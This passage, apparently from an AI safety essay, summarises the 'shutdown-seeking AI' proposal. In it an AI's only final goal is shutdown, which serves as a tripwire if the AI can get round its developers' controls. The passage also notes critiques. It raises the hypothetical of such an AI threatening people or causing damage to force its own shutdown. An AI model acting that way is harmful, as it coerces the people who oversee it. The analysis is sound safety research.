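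More radically, *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes making shutdown an AI's only final goal. The developers would control the off switch and offer to use it in return for useful work. If the AI became capable enough to get round their controls, it would shut itself down, revealing that it had become dangerous. The AI would have no reason to disable this tripwire, because the tripwire would work through the AI's own goal.

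The obvious risk is that an AI with the goal of being shut down might threaten people or cause damage to make them switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson argue that developers can overcome this problem. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* treats the idea as unorthodox and asks under what conditions it would be wise. The idea also depends on developers being able to give an AI exactly the goal they intend, and if they could do that reliably, they would have less need of a tripwire.
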